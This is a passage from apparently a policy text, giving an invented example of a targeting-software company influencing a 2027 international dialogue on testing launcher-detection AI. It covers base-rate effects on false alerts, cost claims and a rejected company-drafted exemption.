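Suppose the company that makes the launcher-detection software wants to submit a paper on testing to the 2027 dialogue. This example is invented, and it assumes the organisers admit companies and accept written views, as they did for the earlier UN work.

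In January the organisers send out an invitation. Even at this stage, a company could exert undue influence by persuading them to ask how governments can speed up testing, which presupposes that delay is the problem. To prevent this, states approve the wording, and they choose "What should a buyer learn from a test?" The organisers send the question to every type of supplier and allow twelve weeks for replies, so that small firms have time to answer.

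The company submits its paper in April and declares that it sells targeting software and would benefit from a test its product can pass. The paper recommends a standard test on 1,000 images of launchers and 1,000 of other vehicles. The company's engineers sincerely prefer equal numbers because that makes products easy to compare. The company adds that in such a test, only about 5 per cent of its software's alerts were false.

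The organisers pass the paper to two independent testers, who notice that armies rarely search places where half the vehicles are launchers. So they apply the software's error rates to the more realistic mix of vehicles in the earlier threshold example.

| | The company's test | A realistic mix |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers present | 1,000 | 100 |
| Other vehicles present | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Launchers found (90 per cent) | 900 | 90 |
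| Other vehicles wrongly flagged (5 per cent) | 50 | 500 |
| Share of alerts that are false | about 5 per cent | about 85 per cent |

If states had adopted the company's test without this review, officers might have trusted alerts that were mostly wrong. The company replies that no single mix is realistic, because a desert road and a city centre have very different traffic. This is a fair point that the testers had missed. They and the company agree that a report should give the two error rates separately, so that each buyer can work out the share of false alerts where its forces operate. A campaign group publishes a reply asking suppliers to list the civilian vehicles that the software most often confuses with launchers.

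Delegates from states without an AI industry receive a plain-language briefing in May, a few weeks before the meeting. At the meeting, the company presents its proposal and says that the tests would cost $3 million per product. Because delegates could easily take this figure as fact and weaken the rule to save money, the chair has also asked a smaller supplier and an independent laboratory for estimates, which come to about $1 million. The company explains that its figure included collecting new footage, which a ministry could provide instead.

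Drafting begins in the summer. The company offers to lend the chair an engineer. The chair declines, but sends the engineer written questions and publishes the answers. A government friendly to the company then proposes a sentence, written by the company, that exempts updates that leave the model's architecture unchanged. The exemption would cover retraining such as the camouflage-net update described earlier, even if the retraining caused more false alerts. The dialogue's rules require governments to name the source of any text they did not write, so other delegates see the company's name. They ask the testers what the exemption would cover, and reject it.

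The safeguard would have failed if the company had explained its idea over dinner and an official had written the sentence afterwards. No disclosure rule can reliably prevent this. Delegates can best protect themselves by asking the testers about every exemption, whoever proposed it.

In the autumn, states agree on a short, non-binding text. It recommends that suppliers report both error rates, name the conditions they have not tested, and repeat the tests after any update that could change either rate. The company clearly influenced the decision to report the two rates separately, but buyers are better informed as a result, so this would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. A sponsor can take the text to the First Committee, and any defence ministry can copy it into its next contract without waiting for a vote.
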